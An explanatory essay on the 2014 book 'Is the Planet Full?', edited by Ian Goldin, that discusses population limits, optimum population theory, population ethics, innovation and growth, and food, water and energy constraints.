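# "Is the Planet Full?" (2014), edited by Ian Goldin: population, limits and humanity's long-term prospects

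## The book, its origin and what Goldin means by "full"

*Is the Planet Full?* is a collection of eleven chapters on whether population growth and limited resources threaten humanity's future. Ian Goldin, a development economist at the University of Oxford, edited it, and Oxford University Press published it in May 2014, mainly for scholars and students in the social sciences. Demographers at the time expected the world's population to reach about ten billion by mid-century, and the contributors ask whether the planet can meet the demands of that many people. They also consider whether a larger population might make more discoveries and have more skilled people to use them, a possibility that books on overpopulation tend to overlook.

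Goldin wrote the first and last chapters himself, and nine other authors wrote one each.

| | Chapter | Author | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | Ian Goldin | Development economics |
| 2 | Optimum Population, Welfare Economics, and Inequality | Anthony B. Atkinson | Economics of inequality |
| 3 | Overpopulation or Underpopulation? | Toby Ord | Moral philosophy |
| 4 | Demographic and Environmental Transitions | Sarah Harper | Population ageing |
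| 5 | Towards a Contemporary Understanding of The Limits to Growth | Ian Johnson | Sustainable development |
| 6 | How can 9-10 Billion People be Fed Sustainably and Equitably …? | Charles Godfray | Population biology, food |
| 7 | Water Scarcity on a Blue Planet | Mark New | Climate science |
| 8 | The Metabolism of a Human-Dominated Planet | Yadvinder Malhi | Ecosystem science |
| 9 | Safe, Effective, and Affordable Health Care for a Bulging Population | Robyn Norton | Public health |
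| 10 | Sourcing Mineral Resources – Problems and Solutions | Anthony Hartwell | Mineral resources |
| 11 | Governance Matters Most | Ian Goldin | Development economics |

Most of the chapters began as talks. The programme of the Oxford Martin School (2011), a research institute at Oxford, lists eight weekly seminars from 13 October to 1 December 2011. During that term, the United Nations announced that the world's population had reached seven billion. Ord (2011) opened the series with *Overpopulation or underpopulation?*, asking whether the world might have too few people. Seven of the eight speakers later wrote chapters. Guy Houlsby, an engineer who spoke on scarce resources, did not. Hartwell wrote the chapter on that subject, and Malhi also joined for the book.

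James Martin, known for his writing about computing, founded the School in 2005 with the largest gift in the university's history. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, he worried that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think about the biggest problems. Goldin, a former World Bank vice-president, was the School's founding director from September 2006 to September 2016.

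### The debate before the book

The argument over whether the Earth can fill up is more than two centuries old. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus held that population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while food grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so something must always hold population down. He called these restraints checks. Preventive checks, such as late marriage, reduce births, while positive checks, such as disease and war, shorten lives. In the 1807 edition, he added that lack of food is the ultimate check but never the immediate one, except in actual famines. People die instead from the illnesses and customs that scarcity causes. A population could therefore remain at its limit for generations without a major famine.

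The Danish economist Ester Boserup reversed the causation, arguing that population pressure drives invention. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, Boserup (1965) concluded from a study of traditional farming systems that farmers seldom change their methods until population growth forces them to. Where land is plentiful, a village can clear a patch of forest, crop it briefly and leave it fallow for twenty years. As the village grows, the villagers shorten the fallow and take up ploughs, manure and irrigation, which require more work but feed more people from the same land. This mechanism does not guarantee that inventions will come in time, and it is more plausible for a village's fields than for the atmosphere.

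In a 1967 article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich attached dates to the Malthusian fear, forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in famines between 1970 and 1985. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* brought him worldwide attention, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). Famines on that scale did not come. Cohen (2017), in *How Many People Can the Earth Support?*, puts the chronically undernourished at 940 million around 1970 and below 800 million in 2017, while the population doubled from 3.7 to 7.5 billion. The share of people going hungry fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), the geographer Danny Dorling faults Ehrlich for stressing population growth at the expense of other factors, and says that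 this emphasis influenced oppressive policies. Ehrlich endorsed Goldin's book, writing that it belonged in the library of anyone trying to understand the human future, though it sometimes showed the gaps that a "broken educational system" leaves in even excellent scholars.

The other landmark is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Meadows, Meadows and colleagues. It was a report for the Club of Rome, an international think tank whose members included Ian Johnson, who wrote the fifth chapter of Goldin's book. From the summer of 1970, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fed data on population, farm output, industrial output, non-renewable resources and pollution into a computer model of the world and ran it under varying assumptions. They concluded that the Earth probably could not support current rates of economic and population growth much beyond 2100, even with advanced technology.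 *The Limits to Growth* is still important for its idea of overshoot. It argues that because damage takes time to appear and governments take time to respond, a society can grow past what its resources can sustain and look prosperous for decades before it declines.

All of these writers assume that there is a limit to how many people the Earth can carry. Casey (2021), reporting a conversation with Joel Cohen, the mathematical biologist whose hunger figures appear above, traces the term "carrying capacity" to sailors of the 1840s, who used it for the cargo a ship could safely bear. Wildlife managers adopted it in the 1870s, and writers on population later applied it to people. Cohen, who published a book on the question in 1995, calls the human version "a specious metaphor" because deer, unlike people, do not choose what to grow or how much to eat. He counts more than ninety published estimates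 since 1679, when the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek estimated a maximum of 13.4 billion. They range from under one billion to more than a billion billion billion, and they have spread further apart over time, whereas estimates of a constant of nature should converge.

A common way to estimate carrying capacity is to divide the largest possible annual harvest by the smallest acceptable ration. Human choices affect both numbers, because the harvest depends partly on farmers' credit, irrigation and trade rules, and the ration on custom and income. Cohen notes that the world's annual cereal crop of about 2.5 billion tonnes held enough energy for ten to twelve billion people, yet in 2015–16 people ate only 43% of it. Animals ate 36%, and most of the rest went to industry. The number of people the same fields could support therefore depends heavily on how much meat people eat. Carrying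 capacity is usable only as the number of people the Earth can support given a technology, a way of living and a set of institutions. Cohen would add values to that list, since somebody has to decide whether a world of humans and cereals alone would be acceptable.

### Goldin's argument

Goldin's introduction to the book starts from a similar position and sets physical space aside. Eight billion people, with a square metre each, would fit on an island smaller than Puerto Rico, but that doesn't show whether they could live well. Goldin is concerned with how many people there are combined with how they live. A world of five billion high consumers could be fuller, in his sense, than a world of more than ten billion poor people. If the total burden is the number of people multiplied by the burden each one imposes, halving the population reduces that burden only if consumption per head less than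 doubles.

He illustrates the point by comparing energy use in New York State with that in the whole of sub-Saharan Africa, but his source, the International Energy Agency's *Energy poverty* (2010), compares only household electricity and leaves out South Africa. New York's 19.5 million inhabitants used about 40 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 791 million Africans. That is about 2,050 kilowatt-hours per person against 50, or forty to one. Only 28% of those Africans had electricity, but even if they used all of it, each had less than a tenth of a New Yorker's supply. The figures don't measure total energy use, because they omit the wood and charcoal on which most sub-Saharan households cooked and the petrol and heating fuel that New Yorkers burned.

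A less quoted estimate in the same report supports Goldin's case better. The IEA calculated that bringing electricity and clean cooking to everyone by 2030 would raise that year's carbon dioxide emissions by 0.8%. At the time, 1.4 billion people had no electricity. Ending the worst energy poverty would have added very little to the burden on the planet, at least while the newly connected households used modest amounts of energy. If they came to use as much as New Yorkers, the added burden would be much larger.

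Goldin does not leave the outcome to individual choice because consumption and childbearing both affect other people. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. A driver's exhaust is the usual example. Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, the revised text of his seminar, applies the idea to births. An extra child may crowd others or may add to a society's dynamism, so parents who weigh only their own costs and benefits could have too many or too few children for the world as a whole.

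Goldin presents the book as addressing four questions: how population growth affects economies, societies and natural systems; whether the planet can support ten billion people; whether larger numbers might bring benefits that researchers have not explored; and how the world could harness the benefits of a healthier, wealthier and larger population. He recruited contributors from different disciplines because these questions cross disciplines. Whether ten billion people can eat, for example, depends on water, which depends partly on climate, and on diets, which change with income. Answering that question requires agronomists who know how to raise yields, economists who can model demand and what people can afford, and specialists who understand aquifers.

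According to a well-known argument, rising incomes eventually reduce the environmental harm caused by how people live. The Environmental Kuznets Curve is the hypothesis that pollution rises with income while a country industrialises, peaks, and then falls as the country grows richer. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality. The proposed reasons for the fall in pollution are that richer citizens demand cleaner air, their governments can afford to enforce rules, and services replace heavy industry.

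Goldin accepts the curve only in part, and the evidence justifies his caution. The curve fits soot and sulphur dioxide in cities fairly well, because these harm people near the source and factories can filter them at tolerable cost. Carbon dioxide is a harder case because most of the harm falls on other countries and later generations, so voters in the emitting country have less reason to pay for a cut. Some of the apparent improvement in rich countries also comes from importing goods whose manufacture pollutes somewhere else. Several rich countries, including Britain, have cut their carbon emissions even after counting imports, which supports the curve, but their emissions per head remain far above those of the poorest countries. Even if the curve holds for every country, the world total can rise for decades if most of humanity is on the upward slope. Some of the damage done in that time,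 such as the extinction of species, can't be reversed once incomes pass the peak.

### Can anyone test whether the planet is full?

Goldin concludes that the planet is not yet full but is filling up. Jarvis (2014), in *Book Review*, takes the book to argue that the planet might be far from full if people managed resources better, did less damage to the environment and improved economies and technology. *Is the Planet Full?*, a notice from the food systems forum TABLE, gives the same reading. But Julia Marton-Lefèvre, then head of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, wrote in her endorsement that "the planet is indeed full", and praised the authors for asking how to share what there is. She apparently saw no conflict with the book, and there may be none, because "full" can describe how people live now or how they could live.

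In the first sense, the claim can be tested. Researchers can assume today's levels of consumption and technology and measure whether forests, soils, fish stocks and the climate are deteriorating. By that test, Goldin's "not yet" looks doubtful. Cockerill (2026), in *Earth's Population Has Surpassed The Planet's Capacity, Study Suggests*, reports a study that found that the Earth cannot sustainably support today's population at current consumption levels. Parolari (2026), in *La Tierra tiene más de 8.000 millones de habitantes*, describes two studies from the same year that cast doubt on whether the planet can sustain its present population indefinitely, while stressing that consumption and inequality are part of the problem. Overshoot would explain how these findings can be true while life expectancy rises.

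In the second sense, those findings do not contradict his claim. He can grant that eight billion people living as they do now are too many and still hold that eight billion, or ten, could live within the planet's limits under better policies. But this claim is hard to disprove, because a defender could blame any shortage, however severe, on bad management. It becomes more testable only if he specifies which technologies and political changes count as achievable, and by when. Ord's chapter partly does this by separating the limit under business as usual from the limit under the best available response. The claim that the planet is "filling up" is easier to check, since it means only that demand is growing faster than the capacity to meet it.

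Even a complete set of measurements would not settle whether the planet is full. Atkinson compares the question to watching buses pass on an Oxford street with signs saying they are full. Each could take one more passenger and still move, but the driver is applying a rule that somebody chose about safety and how much crowding passengers should have to tolerate. Goldin's definition needs a similar choice about how much hardship and loss of nature is acceptable, and over what period. Once that choice is made, scientists can say whether the planet has exceeded the limit. Until then, whether it is full is mainly a policy question, and the title of Goldin's closing chapter, "Governance Matters Most", suggests that he was content to treat it as one.

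## How many people would be best: Atkinson and Ord

Economists have spent more than a century looking for a rule for deciding when a population is too large, and Atkinson set out to explain what they found. Such a rule differs from a limit on how many people can survive. In 1910 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that a country could hold its population steady for centuries and still be terribly overpopulated. The optimum population is the size that is best by a stated measure of welfare. Economists have most often used the sum of everyone's well-being, an approach they call classical utilitarianism and philosophers call the Total View.

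### A rule for a fixed total

Suppose that the world has a fixed total of goods and shares it equally. Each person consumes an amount c and gets from it a level of well-being, or utility, written U(c). If one more person arrives, that person's utility adds U(c) to the sum. The newcomer's share has to come from everyone else, and each unit they give up costs them the marginal utility U′(c), the well-being that the last unit of consumption brings. The total loss is therefore c × U′(c), and the planet is too full when

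U(c) < c × U′(c).

The population is at its optimum when the two sides are equal.

Atkinson borrows the logarithm from the United Nations' original Human Development Index and sets zero utility at $1.25 a day, the Millennium Development Goals' line for extreme poverty. Utility is then ln(c/1.25), where c is daily consumption in dollars. A given percentage change in consumption matters equally to rich and poor, and c × U′(c) always equals 1. The optimum comes where ln(c/1.25) = 1, so c is 1.25 × 2.718, or $3.40 a day. The world average at the time was more than seven times that. At seven times the optimum, an additional person would gain almost three units of utility and reduce everyone else's combined utility by one. On these assumptions, the population could have grown from seven billion in 2011 to 49 billion before total utility began to fall.

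That figure depends heavily on which standard of living is assigned zero utility, the border between a life worth living and one that is not. Here it is $1.25 a day, and a lower level would allow still more people. One way to avoid such large numbers is to set a critical level, A, above zero, as the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed. Adding a person then counts as an improvement only if that person's utility exceeds A, and the optimum requires U(c) = c × U′(c) + A.

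In his seminar paper, Atkinson mistakenly gives the new optimum as (1 + A) × $3.40 a day. With logarithmic utility, the condition becomes ln(c/1.25) = 1 + A, so c = 1.25 × e^(1+A), or e^A × $3.40. If A is 1, the optimum is $9.24 a day, whereas his formula gives $6.80.

The correction strengthens his argument. He says that a high enough critical level would make the existing population too large, and under the corrected formula that level need not be very high. Average consumption of seven times $3.40 is optimal when e^A = 7, so A is about 1.95, the utility of someone living on $8.75 a day. Under the uncorrected formula, A would have to be 6, the utility of someone living on about $500 a day. So anyone who thinks a new life counts as a gain only if it reaches roughly $9 a day should conclude that the world of 2011 was already about full.

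### Inequality, capabilities and robots

Equal sharing is the least realistic part of the model. To model inequality, Atkinson takes some consumption from half the people and gives it to the other half, then lets the population grow as if each person, rich or poor, acquired a clone. Under logarithmic utility the poor lose more utility than the rich gain, so average utility falls, while the utility that existing people lose to each newcomer stays at 1. If half the people lose 50 per cent of mean consumption and the other half gain the same amount, average utility drops by about 0.14, and mean consumption at the optimum rises from $3.40 to about $3.92 a day ($3.40 ÷ √0.75). The same total consumption then supports about 13 per cent fewer people.

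That is a modest change, and the critical level matters far more. In this two-group world, inequality alone would make an average of seven times $3.40 too low only if the poorer half lived on about 24 cents a day.

Inequality can even raise the optimum population. If utility is quadratic, so that marginal utility falls in a straight line as consumption rises, the rich lose almost no utility when they give up some consumption to make room for more people, and this effect outweighs the fall in average utility. Concern for equality can also raise the optimum. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, showed that in a society of equals, a planner who gives extra weight to low utilities will favour a larger population than one who just adds utilities up. Dasgupta admitted that he found this puzzling.

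The clones are also unrealistic, because most new people will be born in poor countries. Of the thirty countries that the UN expected to add at least twenty million people each by 2050, only the United States and Mexico had average incomes above the world mean. Atkinson calculated that if incomes per head and their distribution within each country stayed the same, population growth alone would put another 750 million people below $1.25 a day. This figure measures the increase in poverty that economic growth would have to offset, and he did not offer it as a forecast.

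He also did not conclude that only rich countries should increase their populations. His calculation assumes that a new Zambian's share comes entirely from other Zambians. If the rest of the world provides part of that share, a larger population may still raise welfare. He compares the world to a train where standard class is full but first-class passengers keep briefcases on the seats beside them.

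Utility may not be the right thing to count at all. In the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, what matters is people's freedom to realise their potential. The resources this requires vary between societies. Adam Smith thought that a person needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to take part in social life, and Atkinson suggests that the equivalent is now a mobile phone. Many capabilities also depend on schools, clinics and public order, which a society has to extend to each additional person. Both points imply that a decent life requires more consumption or investment, which is a reason to set the critical level well above $1.25 a day.

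So far, the calculation has included what newcomers consume but not what they produce. James Meade, a British economist, corrected this by subtracting what an extra person adds to production from what that person consumes. If a newcomer produced half of what he or she consumed, the optimum in the logarithmic example would fall to $2.06 a day, which would allow a larger population. If robots largely replaced human labour, new people would add little to output and the optimum population would be smaller. Atkinson took this possibility from an article by James Martin, the Oxford Martin School's founder, about a future in which machines do conventional work.

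He declined to say whether the planet is full. He ended with the beliefs that incline people to one answer or the other:

| Issue | Inclines to "yes, full" | Inclines to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of welfare | A critical level, or capabilities | The classical utilitarian sum |
| Future of labour | Robots largely replace people | Human work stays important |
| Investment in infrastructure and in offsetting climate change | Low | High |
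| Effect of numbers on invention | Doubtful | Strong |
| Concern about global inequality | Greater | Less |
| Redistribution between countries | Unwanted or ineffective | Wanted and effective |

The last two rows often lead the same person to opposite conclusions. Someone who cares about global inequality has a reason to worry about population growth, but is also likely to support the redistribution that would make that growth acceptable.

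### The case for underpopulation

Ord thinks that participants in the public debate have carefully counted the costs of more people but hardly considered the benefits. He divides the benefits into the instrumental benefits people bring to others and the intrinsic value of each person's life to that person. If the benefits outweigh the costs, the world has too few people, even while its population is growing.

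The main instrumental benefit Ord sees in a larger population comes from information goods. A smith has to make a separate hammer for each user. A songwriter may work just as hard on a song, but once it exists anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and its value grows with the number of people who want to hear it. The same applies to software, vaccines and good ideas for running a government. A larger population would have more producers of such goods and a bigger market for them, so tastes too rare to support an artist today could support several. The extra producers would also make more bad work, but Ord sees little harm in that, since people can mostly choose the best.

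In a 2011 opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, Ord argued that with twice as many people doing information work, everyone could have roughly twice the benefits, or the workers could halve their hours. He is more cautious in the printed chapter, where he grants that doubling the population may not double the value, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and nobody has time to watch every good film. He keeps the shorter week as an alternative, with information workers doing 20 hours instead of 40 and producing as much as before.

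Ord uses a thought experiment to consider the intrinsic value of people's lives. Campaigners speak casually of reducing the population by a billion, but fewer than a billion people have ever lived in Britain and Ireland. Suppose the islands had stayed empty and the rest of the world had gone on as usual. Ord thinks this would have been a great loss, even if the islanders had never contributed anything to anyone else.

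The example makes a billion people feel real, but it is less effective at showing that their absence would be a loss, because a reader who imagines the islands empty is mentally removing particular people and a particular history. If nobody had ever lived there, nobody would have missed out, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters.

Ord compares five billion very happy people with ten billion who are almost as happy. The larger population is better on the Total View, which ranks populations by the sum of their well-being. The smaller one is better on the Average View, which ranks them by well-being per person.

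The main objection to the Total View is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. A population a thousand times larger, with lives a hundredth as good, has ten times the total well-being, so the Total View ranks it higher, even if each life is barely worth living. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, arguing that people cannot picture a trillion lives and so give them too little weight.

Atkinson instead questions a step in the usual argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which doubles the population repeatedly and assumes that people are more than half as happy after each doubling as before it. A fixed stock of goods may not allow that. Under his logarithmic measure of utility, one person with $3.40 a day has a utility of 1, while two people with $1.70 each have about 0.6 between them. This shows that the Total View need not lead to a vast, miserable population in practice, but it doesn't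 answer Parfit's objection, which is about whether such a population would be better if it were possible.

The Average View faces a worse problem. In Parfit's case Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and their tyrants truthfully promise that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. Having those children would raise the average, so the Average View implies that people should create another generation in torment. Ord knew of no philosopher who still defended the view, though he noticed that economists still used it.

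He considers two kinds of alternative. Critical-level theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion because they do not count adding lives barely worth living as an improvement, but they have the strange result that adding one miserable life can be better than adding twenty good ones. If the critical level is 10, one new life at −5, which is worse than nothing, counts as a loss of 15, while twenty new lives at 9, all worth living, count as a loss of 20. On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. This explains why the empty islands might be no loss, but it also seems to imply that creating people with hellish lives makes nothing worse, since they would otherwise not have existed.

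The choice between these theories has large practical effects. In *The optimum growth rate for population under critical-level utilitarianism*, Renström and Spataro modelled an economy that produces goods and accumulates capital. The best policy was for the population to grow as fast as possible under classical utilitarianism and as slowly as possible under the Average View. Critical-level utilitarianism gave a rate in between only when the critical level was within a certain range.

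Ord gives no ideal population size. Philosophers have not agreed on how to value extra lives, and there are proofs that every theory must have at least one unwelcome feature. The drawbacks of a larger population are also uncertain. They change with technology and habits and differ from place to place, so he expects the right answer to be a mixture of policies for different regions.

In an essay, Dasgupta and his daughter Aisha put the optimum at about 3.5 billion people, less than half the present population, according to Harcourt (2020) in *Unravelling the 'P' Word in Environment and Development*, a review of Dasgupta's 2019 book *Time and the Generations*. Cafaro, in *What is the optimal human population?*, gives the book's range as 500 million to 5 billion, which suggests that the 3.5 billion figure is much less precise than it looks. Dasgupta gets much smaller numbers than the logarithmic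 example because he starts from what the biosphere can sustain, whereas Atkinson's simple rule takes total consumption as given. Harcourt doubts that such models can guide policy, since they treat humanity as a single population without countries.

### Do more people bring more ideas?

Ord's instrumental case depends on invention, which is also the main reason in Atkinson's list for welcoming a larger population. The simplest argument treats discovery as a lottery. If an economy's productivity depends on the best idea anyone has had, and each person has an independent chance of having a good one, then adding people can improve the best idea but can't make it worse.

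Atkinson calls this argument seductive and distrusts it. The draws are not independent, because researchers build on each other's work and can follow each other into a dead end. A country might keep improving its fingerprinting and neglect the molecular biology that led to DNA identification. The argument also does not establish how large the effect is. If ideas increase only with the square root of population, doubling the population brings 41 per cent more ideas. He found little evidence to settle the matter. Some studies of economic growth assumed that population had no effect, while studies of patents often counted patents per million people and so assumed that the effect was proportional. The economist Alwyn Young reviewed the evidence in 1998 and called it inconsistent.

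Later work has measured part of what was missing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves. They found that doubling computer chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version (2017), they estimated that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

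Part of this fall follows from Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why that should be the benchmark, and Bloom and colleagues conceded that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But people in rich countries have come to expect steady percentage growth, and keeping it up has taken more and more researchers.

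The finding partly weakens and partly supports Ord's argument. Twice as many researchers will not bring twice as much progress if each new discovery is harder than the last. But if growth needs a rising number of researchers, a shrinking population seriously threatens it.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, calculated how seriously a falling population could limit income growth. If ideas raise income by 1 per cent this year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, income grows by 0.99 per cent next year because there are fewer people to have ideas, then by 0.98 per cent, and so on. These yearly growth rates have a finite sum, so income per person levels off at about 2.7 times today's. If ideas also get harder to find, it levels off only 60 to 90 per cent above today's. Living standards stagnate while the population dwindles towards zero, an outcome Jones calls the Empty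 Planet. In his model, a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can reach a point where even the best policy leads to this outcome.

These results count against endless population decline but not against a small population, because in the same kind of model even a small constant population keeps having ideas and getting richer without limit, though more and more slowly. Jones does not offer a forecast. He notes that automation and artificial intelligence might produce enough ideas to keep growth going with fewer people, or that groups with high birth rates might come to make up more of the population. Kortum (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides discussing the paper, was not sure he cared if the last million people on Earth were only 2.7 times richer than people today. Someone who shares Ord's view of intrinsic value would answer that the greater loss is the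 billions of people who never live.

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, combined both concerns in *After the Spike* (2025). They argue that the world's population will peak and then fall, that a stable population would be better than a shrinking one, and that the fall will come too late to help the climate much. Their argument about timing is strong for carbon dioxide, because emissions have to come down within decades and birth rates change population size slowly. It is weaker for forests and wildlife, which would still benefit from a smaller population in 2150. Anyone whose reasoning starts from the biosphere, as Dasgupta's does, could welcome part of the decline that Spears and Geruso want to avoid.

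Eden and Kuruc (2023) weighed the gain from new ideas against the pressure on natural resources. Based on trends in the share of income that goes to natural resources, they conclude that humanity is not yet near the population that would maximise income per person. If land and minerals were holding the economy back, their owners should be taking a growing share of income. But nobody owns the atmosphere or charges for its use, so this test can miss the kind of scarcity that most worries environmentalists.

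A country can also get more researchers by putting a larger share of its people and money into research. This accounts for most of the increase in the United States, where research effort grew 23-fold while the population grew only about two and a half times. Jones points out that ideas cross borders, and that the combined population of the countries that create them is what matters in the long run. That combined population could rise for decades without any growth in the world's population, if more of the children already alive in India or Nigeria had the schools and laboratories that children in rich countries have. Most of the additional people in the UN's projections will be born where schools and laboratories are scarce, and they will add to the world's discoveries only if somebody pays for their education.

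## Physical limits and how far technology can move them

Ord notes that people who argue about limits often mean different things by the word, using food as an example. Farmers already work most of the world's arable land and grow only slightly more than everyone needs, so the world is close to its limit on present diets. The same land could feed far more people without meat, because animals use up most of the energy in the crops they eat. Ord calls the limit on present diets a soft limit, meaning the population beyond which business as usual leads to disaster. Beyond the hard limit, disaster follows even if people use every available technology and policy.

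Between the two limits, a society can avoid disaster by changing how it lives, but the change requires some sacrifice and may not happen. Ord imagines a food shortage in which rich people keep buying meat as prices rise while the poor can no longer afford enough to eat. He points out that calling such a world overpopulated is a choice of words. By that standard, a world of two people would be overpopulated if the stronger one took everything. The hard limit also shifts as the available technologies change.

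### How many people to expect

Sarah Harper's chapter covers the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, which usually ends population growth without any physical limit stopping it. Death rates fall first, as clean water, vaccines and better food keep more children alive. Birth rates stay high for a generation or more, so the population grows quickly. Then parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them, especially where girls stay at school and women can get contraception. Growth continues for decades even after couples average two children, because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

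In parts of Africa, the fall in birth rates stalled around 2000. Schooling explains some of this. The demographers Endale Kebede, Anne Goujon and Wolfgang Lutz found in 2019 that women who reached school age during the economic crises of the 1980s had less education than they would have had if earlier trends had continued, and later had more children. Donors also moved money from family planning to HIV, and many couples still wanted four or more children. Some of the apparent stalls may have been survey errors.

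Goldin writes that the world's population will peak by 2050 at about 9.6 billion. The June 2013 UN revision he cites projects 9.6 billion for 2050, but its central projection is still rising in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a population of 10.2 billion in 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The UN Population Division still listed this revision as its latest in October 2026.

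In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick projected a much earlier peak, of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They found fertility trending down in 219 countries and territories, quickly even in sub-Saharan Africa, with no clear sign of a lasting floor in any of them. The UN assumes that very low birth rates will recover a little. If they don't, Goldin will have been nearly right about the date of the peak, though not because of the figures he cited.

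The revisions to the UN's population projections matter less for the chapters on resources than they seem to. The projection for 2050 has hardly changed since 2013, so the number of people to feed by then is about the same. The revisions mainly change the outlook for the century after 2050, when population growth may stop adding to the pressure on resources.

They will also be older. The US Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over now outnumber the youngest children for the first time in recorded history. Robyn Norton's chapter is about how this affects the cost of health care. Her 2011 lecture in Goldin's seminar series began with the past century's success against childhood deaths and infectious disease. People who survive these threats live long enough to develop heart disease or diabetes, which may need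 treatment for decades. Few poor countries can pay for that treatment in hospitals staffed by specialists, so they need cheaper care. One example is the polypill, a single tablet combining several generic heart drugs. The George Institute, which Norton co-founded, helped to run a trial of it in India and Europe. After about fifteen months, 86 per cent of patients given the polypill were still taking their medicines, against 65 per cent of those on usual care.

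### Food and water

Godfray (2011) warned in *How can 9-10 billion people be fed sustainably and equitably by 2050?*, the lecture behind his chapter, that four decades of cheap food were ending and that the poorest would suffer most. The UN food agency's price index fell by about 30 per cent between 2011 and 2016, then reached a record in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Godfray was right that food would not become reliably cheap again, but prices have not risen steadily, as they would if the world were running out of farmland.

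His main remedy on the supply side is sustainable intensification, which means growing more food on existing farmland with less damage to the environment. Clearing new land would release carbon and destroy habitats, so the extra food has to come from higher yields. In *Food Security* (2010), Godfray, Beddington and colleagues expected demand to rise for at least another forty years and estimated that people waste 30 to 40 per cent of food. In poor countries, most of the loss happens in storage and transport, so better barns would help. Most of the waste in rich countries happens in shops and kitchens, where people would need to change their habits.

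Trade rules matter because a shortage in one country can spread through panic. When India, Vietnam and others restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008, the world price roughly tripled within months, although there had been no major harvest failure.

Ord's meat example is sound as arithmetic, and the gap between the soft and hard limits for food is even wider than he suggests. Mike Berners-Lee and three colleagues calculated in 2018 that the crops the world already grew could meet everyone's nutritional needs in 2050 if people replaced most meat and dairy with plants and ate the crops they now feed to animals. TABLE reports from the same paper that if diets continue on their present path, farmers would have to grow 119 per cent more edible crops by then to feed the same number of people.

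It is a much weaker guide to what will happen. People tend to eat more meat as they grow richer, and few governments have tried to stop them. *Managing the global land resource* (2018) concludes that sustainable intensification may not be enough unless waste falls and diets change, so a plan that relies only on yields would need technology to make up for habits people are reluctant to change.

Water is a different kind of limit because rain replaces it and a surplus in Norway doesn't help a farmer in Yemen. Mark New, who wrote the chapter on water, asked in his 2011 lecture whether the world was short of water or of ideas. According to Goldin's summary, the chapter distinguishes blue, green and grey water. Blue water is what people draw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Green water is rain held in the soil, which crops use where it falls. In water-use accounting, grey water usually means the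 volume needed to dilute pollution to an acceptable level. Arjen Hoekstra and Mesfin Mekonnen estimated in 2012 that humanity's water footprint is 74 per cent green, 11 per cent blue and 15 per cent grey, and that farming accounts for 92 per cent of the total.

Trade in food is a way to move water. Growing a tonne of wheat takes about 1,800 cubic metres of water, so a dry country saves roughly that much for every tonne it imports. Economists call this trade in virtual water. Dry countries sometimes export virtual water too. Saudi Arabia pumped ancient groundwater to become a leading wheat exporter by the early 1990s, and gave up the policy only after using much of the water.

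Desalination can remove the limit on water for cities but not for most farmland. Large facilities can desalinate seawater for roughly 50 cents a cubic metre, so a day's household water costs a few cents per person. Growing a kilogram of wheat entirely on this water would take about 90 cents' worth of it, several times what the wheat sells for. Even if the price of desalination halved, growing staple crops this way would lose money.

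### Energy and metals

Yadvinder Malhi, an ecosystem scientist, measures humanity's demands on the planet by sociometabolism, the rate at which a society uses energy, including the energy that flows through its machines, buildings and transport. *ONE Annual Event Keynote Lecture* (Sokolovski, 2021) describes a later lecture in which he put the metabolism of all life on land at 150 terawatts (trillion watts) and humanity's in 2010 at 17 per cent of that. That is roughly 3,700 watts per person, compared with about 100 for a human body alone. In a middle-of-the-road scenario, humanity's share doubles to about a third by 2050. If everyone used as much energy as the average Chinese citizen did at the time of the lecture, the share would be 40 per cent.

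The 17 per cent figure compares two flows; it does not mean that people take 17 per cent of what plants produce. Most of the human flow comes from coal, oil and gas. Columbia Climate School's *Planet Earth May Have a Metabolism Problem* (2019) reports that Malhi calls these fuels an "energy time machine" because they hold sunlight that plants captured long ago. If solar panels replaced them, the ratio could keep rising while the harm fell. Malhi also acknowledges that his measure ignores who is responsible, and that North America and Europe have caused over half of the climate problem.

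A better measure of what people take from other species is their share of plant growth, counting both what they harvest and what they prevent by altering the land. The Journalist's Resource, a digest of academic research, reports that this share rose from 13 per cent in 1910 to 25 per cent in 2005, while the population grew nearly fourfold and economic output 17-fold. Although the total share nearly doubled, the share per person roughly halved, in large part because yields rose.

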